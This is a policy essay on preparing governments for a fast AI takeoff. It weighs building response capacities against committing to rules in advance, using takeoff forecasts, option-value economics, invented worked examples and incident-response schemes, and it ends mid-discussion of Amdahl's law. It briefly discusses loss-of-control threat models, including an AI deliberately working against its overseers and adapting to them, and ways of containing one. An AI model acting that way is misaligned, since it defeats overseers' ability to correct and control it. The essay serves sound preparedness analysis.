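# Preparing Capacities Instead of Decisions for a Fast AI Takeoff

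## Short windows, lock-in and two ways to prepare

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far stronger AI within months or less. The vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classified takeoffs by duration in 2014. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). Most of today's forecasts would fall at the quick end of Bostrom's moderate range, which would still be fast for a legislature.

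Such a rise worries governments because it leaves a short window, the period in which human action can still change or reverse an outcome. If a ministry learns of a dangerous system in March and would normally need a year to consult and legislate, the outcome may be settled by May. A government can prepare in two ways. It can decide now what it will do if a stated situation arises, or it can build the means to decide well when the time comes, such as trained staff, legal options, sources of information and contacts in other governments. An essay on "radical optionality" argues for building the means first, because a wrong rule is hard to undo.

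### Why the window could be short

Most arguments for a fast takeoff begin with AI research. If AI systems take over improving AI, each generation helps to produce the next one sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration of this kind that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses mainly on software. Better chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, but a company can use a better training method almost immediately to train the systems that look for the next improvement.

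The loop might also stop accelerating. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, many times over. If the first digital researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain and later gains keep shrinking, progress speeds up only briefly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that past gains in several software fields usually met the condition for acceleration, and they put the odds of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

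If the loop does take hold, it will run inside a company's data centres, where outsiders may see little until the company releases something. Even the data that would show how likely such a loop is sit inside AI companies, a complaint that the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson raise in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The length of a takeoff is therefore a poor guide to how long a government will have to act. If a takeoff lasts twelve months and ministers hear of it in the tenth, they have two months, or less if the point of no return comes before the end. The window for action can also outlast the takeoff, if a very powerful system stays under its developer's control.

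Another problem is how slowly people make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle on a response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. In a second version, technology keeps its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They grant that AI advisers might help, but argue that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions.

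### How long a takeoff might last

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts to suppose that human-level machine intelligence existed. The experts then estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. These were guesses by informed people, made before anyone had seen a modern language model and without an account of how the process would go.

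MacAskill and Moorhouse work from growth rates instead. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute the same amount. By their estimate, it was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, with efficiency contributing tenfold and more chips 2.5-fold. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade needs about a 600-fold rise in total research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. Because experiments and laboratory equipment would slow progress, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, where power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and no software feedback loop takes hold, AI research effort rises about ten million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The weak point in their argument is the premise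 that AI will match human researchers at all, which they expect within two decades. They also describe ten years of hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, which is a different planning problem from a single window of a few weeks.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider the narrower case of a software loop that has already started. They give about a 60% chance that the loop compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 40% chance that it does so in four months or less. For ten years of progress, the chances fall to about 20% and 10%. These estimates come from a model with three main parameters, none of them well measured, and readers can enter their own values on a website.

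The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its mind twice in 2026. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) takes about a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch the same step from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November the group had returned to a faster forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI that makes human researchers dispensable will probably arrive during 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. On that view the two milestones could easily fall within months of each other.

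The largest single input to that forecast is one outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, Anthropic. The group's own most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance, and the post calls its analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. The median dates also vary by method, from February 2027 to mid-2028. More important for governments, the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so it estimates what happens if the window goes unused. Dwarkesh Patel's (2026) podcast interview *Paul Christiano* includes a starker forecast with the same assumption. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

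These recent estimates mostly put the takeoff at several months to a year or two if the loop takes hold, and none centres on days. If a government has only days or weeks to respond, the more likely reason is that it found out late, or that one incident moved fast within a longer takeoff.

### The pace at the end of 2026

The most-watched measure of how fast AI is improving is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*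 (2026), METR's original chart had the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, and the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in March 2025, used a doubling time of about seven months. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

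A steady exponential is also not a takeoff, and this one mainly covers work whose results a computer can check. METR has tested models on tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether that matters depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that most of it can be checked, because labs care whether a new recipe makes training more efficient and have little use for theory for its own sake.

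Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with AI automating some components while humans remained involved. A month later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The findings may differ because the companies do or because the methods do. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, that is slower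 than the explosion Davidson and Houlden model, in which three years of progress happen in one year, an average of three times the normal pace.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical of the same evidence. In a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) hosted in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50%. They disagree about whether better AIs, working with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, could keep finding improvements through many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that either figure calls for a serious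 plan. That seems right, since a government that prepares for other disasters at far lower odds could accept Erdil's number and still want to be ready.

### Two senses of lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, and in this debate the word covers two quite different things.

One kind of lock-in is a bad outcome in the world that is hard or impossible to reverse. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly" or "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and bases its response scheme on the difference between the two. If regaining control is extremely costly, there is still something to contain. If it is impossible, the outcome is fixed indefinitely, though it need not mean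 extinction. The window for response closes at that boundary, and Gruetzemacher argues that governments can move it. If people keep a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly, or if autonomous machines need authorisation that an AI cannot forge, some cases shift from impossible to extremely costly. A small group that used advanced AI to seize a state could also cause this kind of lock-in, because it might be just as hard to remove.

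The second kind of lock-in is a bad rule that is hard to undo. Repealing a law takes a new majority, and by then companies have built products and compliance departments around it. Changing a treaty takes the consent of the other parties. Governments can ordinarily tolerate these delays and learn by trial and error, but in a fast takeoff a bad rule may still be in force when the next decision is due. Some rules would also directly cause the first kind of lock-in. For example, a hurried order that put all advanced AI development under one state project would give its managers power that nobody could easily take back.

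Governments that act quickly are more likely to make a bad rule, but waiting raises the risk of a bad outcome. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The most drastic measures on Gruetzemacher's list include shutting down power supplies, which could affect life-support equipment on an enormous scale, so a shutdown in response to a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But Gruetzemacher also warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, in which case a government that deliberated carefully would act too late. A bad rule can usually be fixed, though not without losses, while a true loss of control perhaps cannot be reversed. This favours speed when the danger is clear, but much less when officials can't yet tell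 what is happening.

### Capacity and prepared decision

A capacity is a standing ability to respond (people, powers, information, contacts) that leaves the choice of response open. A prepared decision is a response a government chooses in advance for a stated situation.

A government can prepare in two ways for a new model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. It might employ a trained team that can assess the model within days and tell ministers what it can do and how certain the team's findings are. Ministers then remain free to allow the release, restrict it, ask for changes or forbid it. Alternatively, the government might have a rule that any model scoring above a set level on a stated test must be withdrawn. A rule like this, which takes effect automatically, is called an if-then commitment. Its great attraction is that it requires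 no deliberation on the day. Companies also know in advance which results would force a withdrawal.

The rule's weakness is its reliance on the score. If legislators had set the limit at a time horizon of 24 hours, a model measured at 30 hours would have to be withdrawn. But if the human testers had been systematically faster or slower, to the degree that ErnestScribbler considers, the same model could have scored anywhere from about 13 to 69 hours. The rule would also count success on checkable tasks and miss judgement, where models are weaker at present and where a sudden improvement might matter more. A team could consider all of this, but it would need days, and it could still be wrong or give in to pressure from a minister or a company.

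The choice depends partly on whether the danger is accidental or deliberate. For accidental failures, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. These are decisions made in advance, and a mistaken halt does limited harm because operators can reset the circuit-breakers quickly. For an AI that deliberately works against its overseers and adapts to what they do, Gruetzemacher prefers graduated steps that somebody has to authorise, with verification along the way.

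In practice the two forms of preparation depend on each other. A legal power to order a model's withdrawal is a capacity, and it becomes a prepared decision once the statute also fixes when officials must use it. Applying the rule also requires the team to run the test, because a government without its own testers would have to accept the developer's reported score.

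## The argument for building capacity before choosing a policy

Two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI have made the fullest case for building capacity first. Their paper *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), published in April, advises governments to avoid strict AI rules for now and build up the ability to regulate AI well later. They want governments to collect information from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. They think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures, and that a measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worthwhile.

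### Four premises

The argument starts from the premise that there is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years. Winter and Bullock use the term for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They leave the defence of this premise to others. Bullock (2026), a shorter version published in July, assumes only a small chance within about fifteen years, which even a sceptic like Ege Erdil could accept.

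Winter and Bullock also assume deep uncertainty about what future AI systems will be able to do, what harm and good will come of them, and which policies would work. Developers sometimes don't know what their own models can do. People are also bad at taking exponential growth seriously. Winter and Bullock's best example is the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or shrink while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. But the agency's mistake was to underestimate speed, which is a reason to prepare early and doesn't tell us whether to prepare capacities or rules.

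The next claim is that some government oversight is inevitable. Transformative AI would probably have military uses, perhaps as important as those of nuclear fission, and hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. This comparison gives good reason to expect governments to step in at some point, but no reason to expect them to do it well, so Winter and Bullock think companies have as much interest as the public in a competent regulator.

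Finally, they hold that institutions take years to build. A government has to find scarce experts, arrange secure testing and write powers that are flexible and lawful. If it starts only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. If institutions could be built quickly, a government could do nothing now and hire people when it needed them.

The first and last premises are in more tension than the essay suggests. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a programme that began in April 2026 and needed several years would be half finished when it was needed. So the argument is strongest if transformative AI is some years away, and weaker if it is very near or very far off. Winter and Bullock accept part of this. They say that most of the preparation will be redundant if progress stalls, and that governments may need real rules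 at once if grave risks are already appearing.

### Rules that missed their target

Winter and Bullock's main evidence against early rules is that legislators have been bad at predicting technology. The US Congress tried to get ahead of home copying with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital audio recorders, but personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The US government mostly left the early internet alone, and that choice looks better in hindsight.

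Two cases from one country are thin evidence for so general a claim, because they can't show how often early rules fail. The Act's failure was also fairly harmless, since an obsolete law about tape recorders did not stop anyone from building something better. It shows that legislators can target the wrong thing, but not that a wrong rule leaves a country stuck with it.

Their AI example is closer to the problem. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have placed safety duties on developers of the most capable models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which made sense in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the state of the art at the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, one of the world's most capable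 models could have fallen outside it within months, and legislators would have had to pass a new bill to fix the threshold.

The comparison is a little unfair to the bill. The DeepSeek figure covers a single run, so it leaves out the earlier experiments and the later training that turned the base model into R1. SB 1047 would also still have covered every model that cost more than $100 million. Even so, a threshold fails at its main purpose if it misses a leading model.

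Winter and Bullock would let an agency write the definition, because an agency can update it faster than a legislature can. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had done roughly that. They think the legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. The rigid number was therefore useful, because a regulator who can change a definition at will can't make that promise. The EU's AI Act mixes the two methods. The European AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but the Act itself attaches the duties to models, not to the companies that make them. Developers who modify an existing model therefore often can't tell whether they have made a new one and taken on the duties that come with it.

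Winter and Bullock accept some prepared decisions. They list if-then commitments among the flexible rules they favor, since such a rule imposes no burden until its condition is met. They oppose detailed rules that bind immediately.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reached a similar position five months earlier. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) also starts from the problem that AI moves faster than the policy cycle. Early proposals have to rely on projections, but a government that waits for full evidence will be too late, because good safeguards take time to develop. The paper recommends three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to spot new AI abilities and work out what they mean for security. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk appears. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage after something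 has gone wrong. Each should improve the others. For example, officials who have handled an incident know better what to look for and which rules to revise.

CNAS gives more attention than Winter and Bullock to the hours and days after an accident, and it would decide more in advance. It wants officials to write contingency plans for particular AI risks, including one for compulsory testing and information-sharing if voluntary arrangements fail. Such a plan settles much of the response but leaves open whether to use it. CNAS also has its own reason for preparing, which is that an AI disaster that caught the government unprepared could set AI back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

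### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists worked out the logic of such choices in the 1970s, mostly using forests as the example. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland. It knows fairly well what the crops will be worth, but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. The government can keep the forest now and still clear it later, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it.

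An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare the value of the farmland with the average estimate for the forest and choose the larger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method favors clearing too much, because it ignores that the government will know more later and can use that knowledge only if it still has the forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result while studying a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

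The extra value of the open choice has a simple form in the smallest version of the model, which Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out step by step. There are two periods. Clearing the land yields D₁ in the first period and D₂ in the second, and both are known. Keeping the forest yields P₁ now. Its later value will be either low, in which case farmland is better, or high (call it H), in which case the forest is better. The chance of the high value is p, and the government counts future benefits at a discount factor a, a little below 1. Suppose farmland looks better on average in the second period. A planner who ignores learning will then clear the land now whenever D₁ is greater than P₁. A planner who expects to learn the forest's true value before the second period will clear it now only if

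D₁ − P₁ > a × p × (H − D₂).

The right-hand side is the average loss from clearing a forest that the government will later wish it had kept. It leaves out the case in which the forest turns out to be worthless, because the government can still clear it then.

Economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a different "option value" in environmental economics. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a real prospect of learning. Graham-Tomasi points out that if nothing can ever reveal a mistake, the prospect of learning should not change the decision. Some later economists doubted that the result held once governments could choose how much land to clear, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*,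 concluded that it holds widely and that the exceptions are rather special.

In Winter and Bullock's argument, passing a binding rule is like clearing the forest. A government that passes one gets some benefit immediately but may be stuck with the rule when it learns what AI is like.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show what the argument depends on. A government faces one of two equally likely situations. The main danger comes either from people who misuse released models or from systems that their developers can't control. Each situation calls for a different policy. The right policy is worth 100, the wrong one is worth −50, and no response is worth 0.

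If the government commits to one policy today, it has an even chance of being right, so committing is worth 25 on average. If it waits until it knows which situation it is in, it gains 100 provided it responds in time. The chance of responding in time, q, depends on how soon officials hear of the trouble, how long they take to decide, and how fast an order takes effect. Waiting is then worth q × 100 on average.

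An unprepared government might have a q of 0.2. Waiting is then worth 20 and committing is worth 25, so it should commit now, even though it is only guessing. If it can spend 5 on capacity and raise q to 0.8, waiting is worth 80 minus 5, or 75, three times the value of committing.

So far the example assumes that officials always recognise the situation correctly. If they are right only 70% of the time, a timely response is worth 55 on average instead of 100, and waiting is worth 39. If they are right half the time, they know no more than they do today, and waiting is worth 15 because they have paid for the capacity and still miss the window one time in five.

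| Course | Chance of responding in time | Officials identify the situation correctly | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | – | – | 25 |
| Wait without capacity | 0.2 | always | 20 |
| Wait with capacity | 0.8 | always | 75 |
| Wait with capacity | 0.8 | 70% | 39 |
| Wait with capacity | 0.8 | 50% | 15 |

In this example, officials have to be right at least 58% of the time for waiting to beat committing in advance. That could be hard to achieve during the first days of an AI incident. A government that responded quickly but kept misreading the evidence would be better off with a rule it had chosen years before.

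The price of the capacity matters far less. If officials always recognise the situation, the government could pay up to 55 and still do at least as well as by committing. At 70% accuracy, it could still pay 19. This supports Winter and Bullock's relaxed attitude to spending, but not their remark that a 5% chance of some benefit is enough. Almost any programme could pass that test, so it would give officials no way to choose between a good testing team and a bad one.

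The argument also assumes that rules are hard to undo. Suppose the government buys the capacity, commits to one policy anyway, and replaces that policy if it turns out to be wrong. With the same 80% chance of switching in time, this approach would be worth 80, slightly more than waiting, because half the time the first policy would be right and no switch would be needed. Waiting is better only if the chance of replacing a wrong policy in time is below about 73%.

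In the economists' models, learning is also easier than it will be for governments dealing with AI. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) assumes that knowledge arrives whatever the decision-maker does, either with time or from separate research. But a ministry will not learn much about a system inside a company's data centre just by waiting. It usually has to require the company to report, and that requirement is itself a binding rule. Delaying other rules therefore only makes sense if some rules come first.

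### What can wait for better AI

Better AI might help a government respond faster and learn more, since it could analyse evidence and draft a response. Some people conclude that nearly everything except alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can wait until such AI exists. They argue that superintelligence can solve the remaining problems if alignment succeeds, and that no other preparation matters if alignment fails, because superintelligence takes over.

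MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. In their paper for Forethought, they say that a manual search for drug candidates will matter little once AI can do the job far faster, and that preparing now for nanotechnology has limited value, since it would probably come late in the takeoff. But other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and it would then control any more powerful AI that came afterwards. Better AI also can't do much about delays that come from people. Treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will probably have been there for some time.

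Countries can also set lasting precedents before anyone has better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons too.

In their most interesting case, learning more does harm. The United States and China might agree today that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, nearly everyone within a country can agree to rules against a seizure of power as long as nobody knows who would be in a position to attempt one. Winter and Bullock want governments to make binding decisions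 "under as little uncertainty as possible". But uncertainty makes these agreements possible, so a government that waits until it knows more will miss the chance to make them.

### Do capacities cause lock-in too?

Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, but the same would be true of much of what they recommend. A new agency acquires staff, a budget and politicians who defend it. A reporting duty needs a threshold, and companies build their procedures around it. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would be unlikely to undo a broad ban on state AI laws, since it passed only 27 bills in 2023 that became law. But it would be just as unlikely to repair a badly drafted reporting law.

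The capacities a government builds also limit what it can notice. If a reporting duty used SB 1047's $100 million threshold, officials might never hear of a dangerous model that cost less to train. An agency that has spent five years learning to test single models may be slow to recognise a danger that comes from thousands of AI agents working together. Missing such dangers would lower the officials' accuracy in the worked example. So a government can narrow its later choices by building capacities, even if it chooses no policy in advance.

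These effects are milder than those of a substantive rule. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect fades when people stop supporting it and how far they could undo it if they tried. By that standard, a poor reporting threshold is a modest problem, since it leaves a blind spot and some wasted paperwork until somebody corrects it. A licensing system is harder to reverse because it determines who may build advanced AI, and the companies that hold licences will fight to keep it.

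Some capacities have the opposite problem and disappear too easily. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order behind it, and officials abandoned the proposal. A capacity that rests on an executive order is easy to correct but also easy to lose, and a statute makes both harder. Winter and Bullock propose granting the powers by statute and letting an agency update the details. This seems the best compromise available, although it depends on the agency using its discretion well.

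Powers can also expand beyond their original purpose. Winter and Bullock describe their proposals as common-sense measures that hardly lend themselves to abuse. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees with all their recommendations but doubts that claim, noting that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

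Building capacity also leaves open when to use it. A reader commenting on Bullock's article calls this the harder problem. Officials who can always learn more by waiting may never act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would be a limited kind of prepared decision, because it would settle when a government chooses a policy but leave the policy open.

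### The case for binding rules now

Some critics want strict rules immediately, such as a ban on some AI research or a licensing system under which developers must first prove that a system is safe. Many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids anything that might endanger the public until someone proves it harmless. Winter and Bullock reply that this form would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignores the harm that regulation can do. They do not object to the EU's version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting.

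A more careful argument focuses on extinction. If a loss is effectively infinite, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They add that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be infinite too. This second reply answers the argument from infinite loss, but it leaves open whether waiting is wise.

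Option value can itself favour an early rule, which Winter and Bullock do not address. Fisher and Hanemann applied the theory to pollution, where doing nothing is the irreversible step. A government that controls pollution can let it resume if it later finds that the lake was safe, but it can't go back if it waits and the lake dies. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing effects. A policy imposes costs that society can't recover, which favours waiting, but damage may also be permanent, which favours acting now, sometimes even when the policy fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that in environmental policy the first effect, which includes political inflexibility, is often larger. That supports Winter and Bullock's argument, but loss of control over AI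 may be much worse and harder to reverse than most environmental damage.

The worked example gave a missed window a value of 0, which favors waiting. Suppose instead that a missed window has a value of −250, and that even the wrong rule would have averted the worst outcome. The value of waiting with full capacity and perfect information then falls from 75 to 25, the same as committing now. If officials are right only 70% of the time, a value of −70 for a missed window is enough to lower the value of waiting to 25. Anyone who thinks a missed window could mean a permanent loss of control therefore has good reason to want some binding rules early. These rules should help in either situation, and a government should be able to relax them later.

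Strict rules need capacity too. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), a conversation about the essay, discusses why the European approach risks regulating without the expertise to enforce the rules. A licence means little if the office that grants it can't test the system. Winter and Bullock also argue that sweeping measures, such as an international ban on frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so their supporters should back capacity in the meantime. This is sensible political advice, though judging by the invented numbers, capacity combined with a few early rules would often do better than capacity alone.

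### The case for leaving AI to the market

Others think governments should mostly stay out. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", in which the state enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear energy has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear power would have prevented. But they think a purely hands-off policy makes sense only if AI never becomes very powerful. If it does, governments will want control for national security reasons, and a government that has prepared nothing is likely to regulate harshly and badly.

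A sceptic might answer that a regulator with more power will find more to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this the worry about giving the government a hammer, and Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers or use them too soon. He still expects companies to benefit, because if fast progress leads to a sudden public demand for regulation, they may be glad to deal with officials who know what they are doing. This argument assumes that the public would demand regulation and that politicians would give in. Otherwise, keeping the government weak would restrain it, and the sceptic would have the better argument.

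A middle position would have private bodies do most of the regulating. Dean Ball has proposed such a system, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock like much of this approach, but point out that both proposals need a skilled public office to license the private regulators and dismiss the bad ones. Companies that agree on a safety standard also have no legal means of making a rival follow it when billions of dollars are at stake.

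Deciding to leave AI alone can also cause lock-in. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock accept that Congress will eventually have to override some state laws, but they want it to decide on a federal approach first, even if that approach is to deregulate. The ban would have blocked most AI laws from the only legislatures passing them, with no federal rule to replace them.

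## Where the time goes between the first sign of trouble and a response

In the worked example, whether it was wise to wait depended heavily on the government's chance of responding in time. That chance depends on the response time, which runs from the first sign of trouble until a measure is carried out. Weighing the options may take up very little of that time. Officials can lose days because nobody has noticed the problem, because the person who noticed doesn't know whom to call, or because a lawyer is still looking for a legal power that covers the response. Preparation can shorten these delays without settling the response in advance, so the case for building capacity depends on how long they are.

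### Seven steps

A government that intervenes in an AI incident has to complete seven steps. The table shows roughly how they correspond to two existing schemes. One is the lifecycle for computer-security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, which Gruetzemacher takes as a starting point. The other is from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the think tank RAND.

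| Step | Complete when | NIST lifecycle | Somani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | somebody notices that something is wrong | Detection and analysis | Detection |
| Establish the cause | investigators know which system is responsible | Detection and analysis | Detection |
| Notify | the news reaches someone who can start a response | no separate phase | Escalation |
| Assemble people | experts and decision-makers are in contact | no separate phase | Escalation |
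| Confirm legal authority | lawyers have settled which orders are lawful | no separate phase | no separate stage |
| Deliberate | those in charge have chosen a measure | no separate phase | Escalation |
| Carry out | the measure takes effect | Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment and mitigation |

The NIST lifecycle also has a preparation phase before the incident and a review afterwards. It has little between detection and response because it is meant for organisations that defend their own computers, and they rarely need a lawyer's opinion before unplugging a server. A ministry that wants to stop a system in somebody else's data centre needs a legal opinion, and it also needs to find the right people and get them talking.

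Gruetzemacher separates verification from detection, and splits the response into containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and threat neutralisation, which removes its source. If responders relax containment before neutralising the threat, they are back where they started and may have to carry out the response twice. Gruetzemacher sets detection and verification aside, partly because a response ought to work even when those steps go badly. That is a sensible aim for an emergency shutdown, but it leaves out two steps that can take most of the time.

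In the RAND study, plans are thinnest in the middle of the process. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Without a threshold, whoever sees the first alert has to decide alone whether it is serious enough to alert anyone else. Somani and colleagues also point out that detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. They recommend shared criteria for detection, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and fast, flexible containment measures.

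A playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), sorts incidents by seriousness instead of dividing the response into stages. It rates twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for how much harm an event does and to how many people, and one for how hard it is to stop. This yields three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control when the economic damage reaches the level at which the US government counts an event as national.

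Degrees like these could save time, because an official could use them to decide whether to call a regulator or the head of government. But the official has to judge the degree early, when the evidence is poorest. Stix and colleagues worry about both raising the alarm over small failures and missing an early warning. Much of their playbook covers measures other than a quick response, such as advising people who deploy AI to limit the settings in which a system works, the resources it can reach and the actions it may take without permission. These limits don't speed up the response, but they give responders more time by reducing how much damage a system can do in a day.

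### How much preparation can save

Suppose the seven steps take a total time T, and preparation makes a share p of that time k times faster. The untouched part still takes (1 − p)T, and the rest now takes pT/k. The new total is

T(1 − p + p/k).

However large k becomes, the total never falls below (1 − p)T. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

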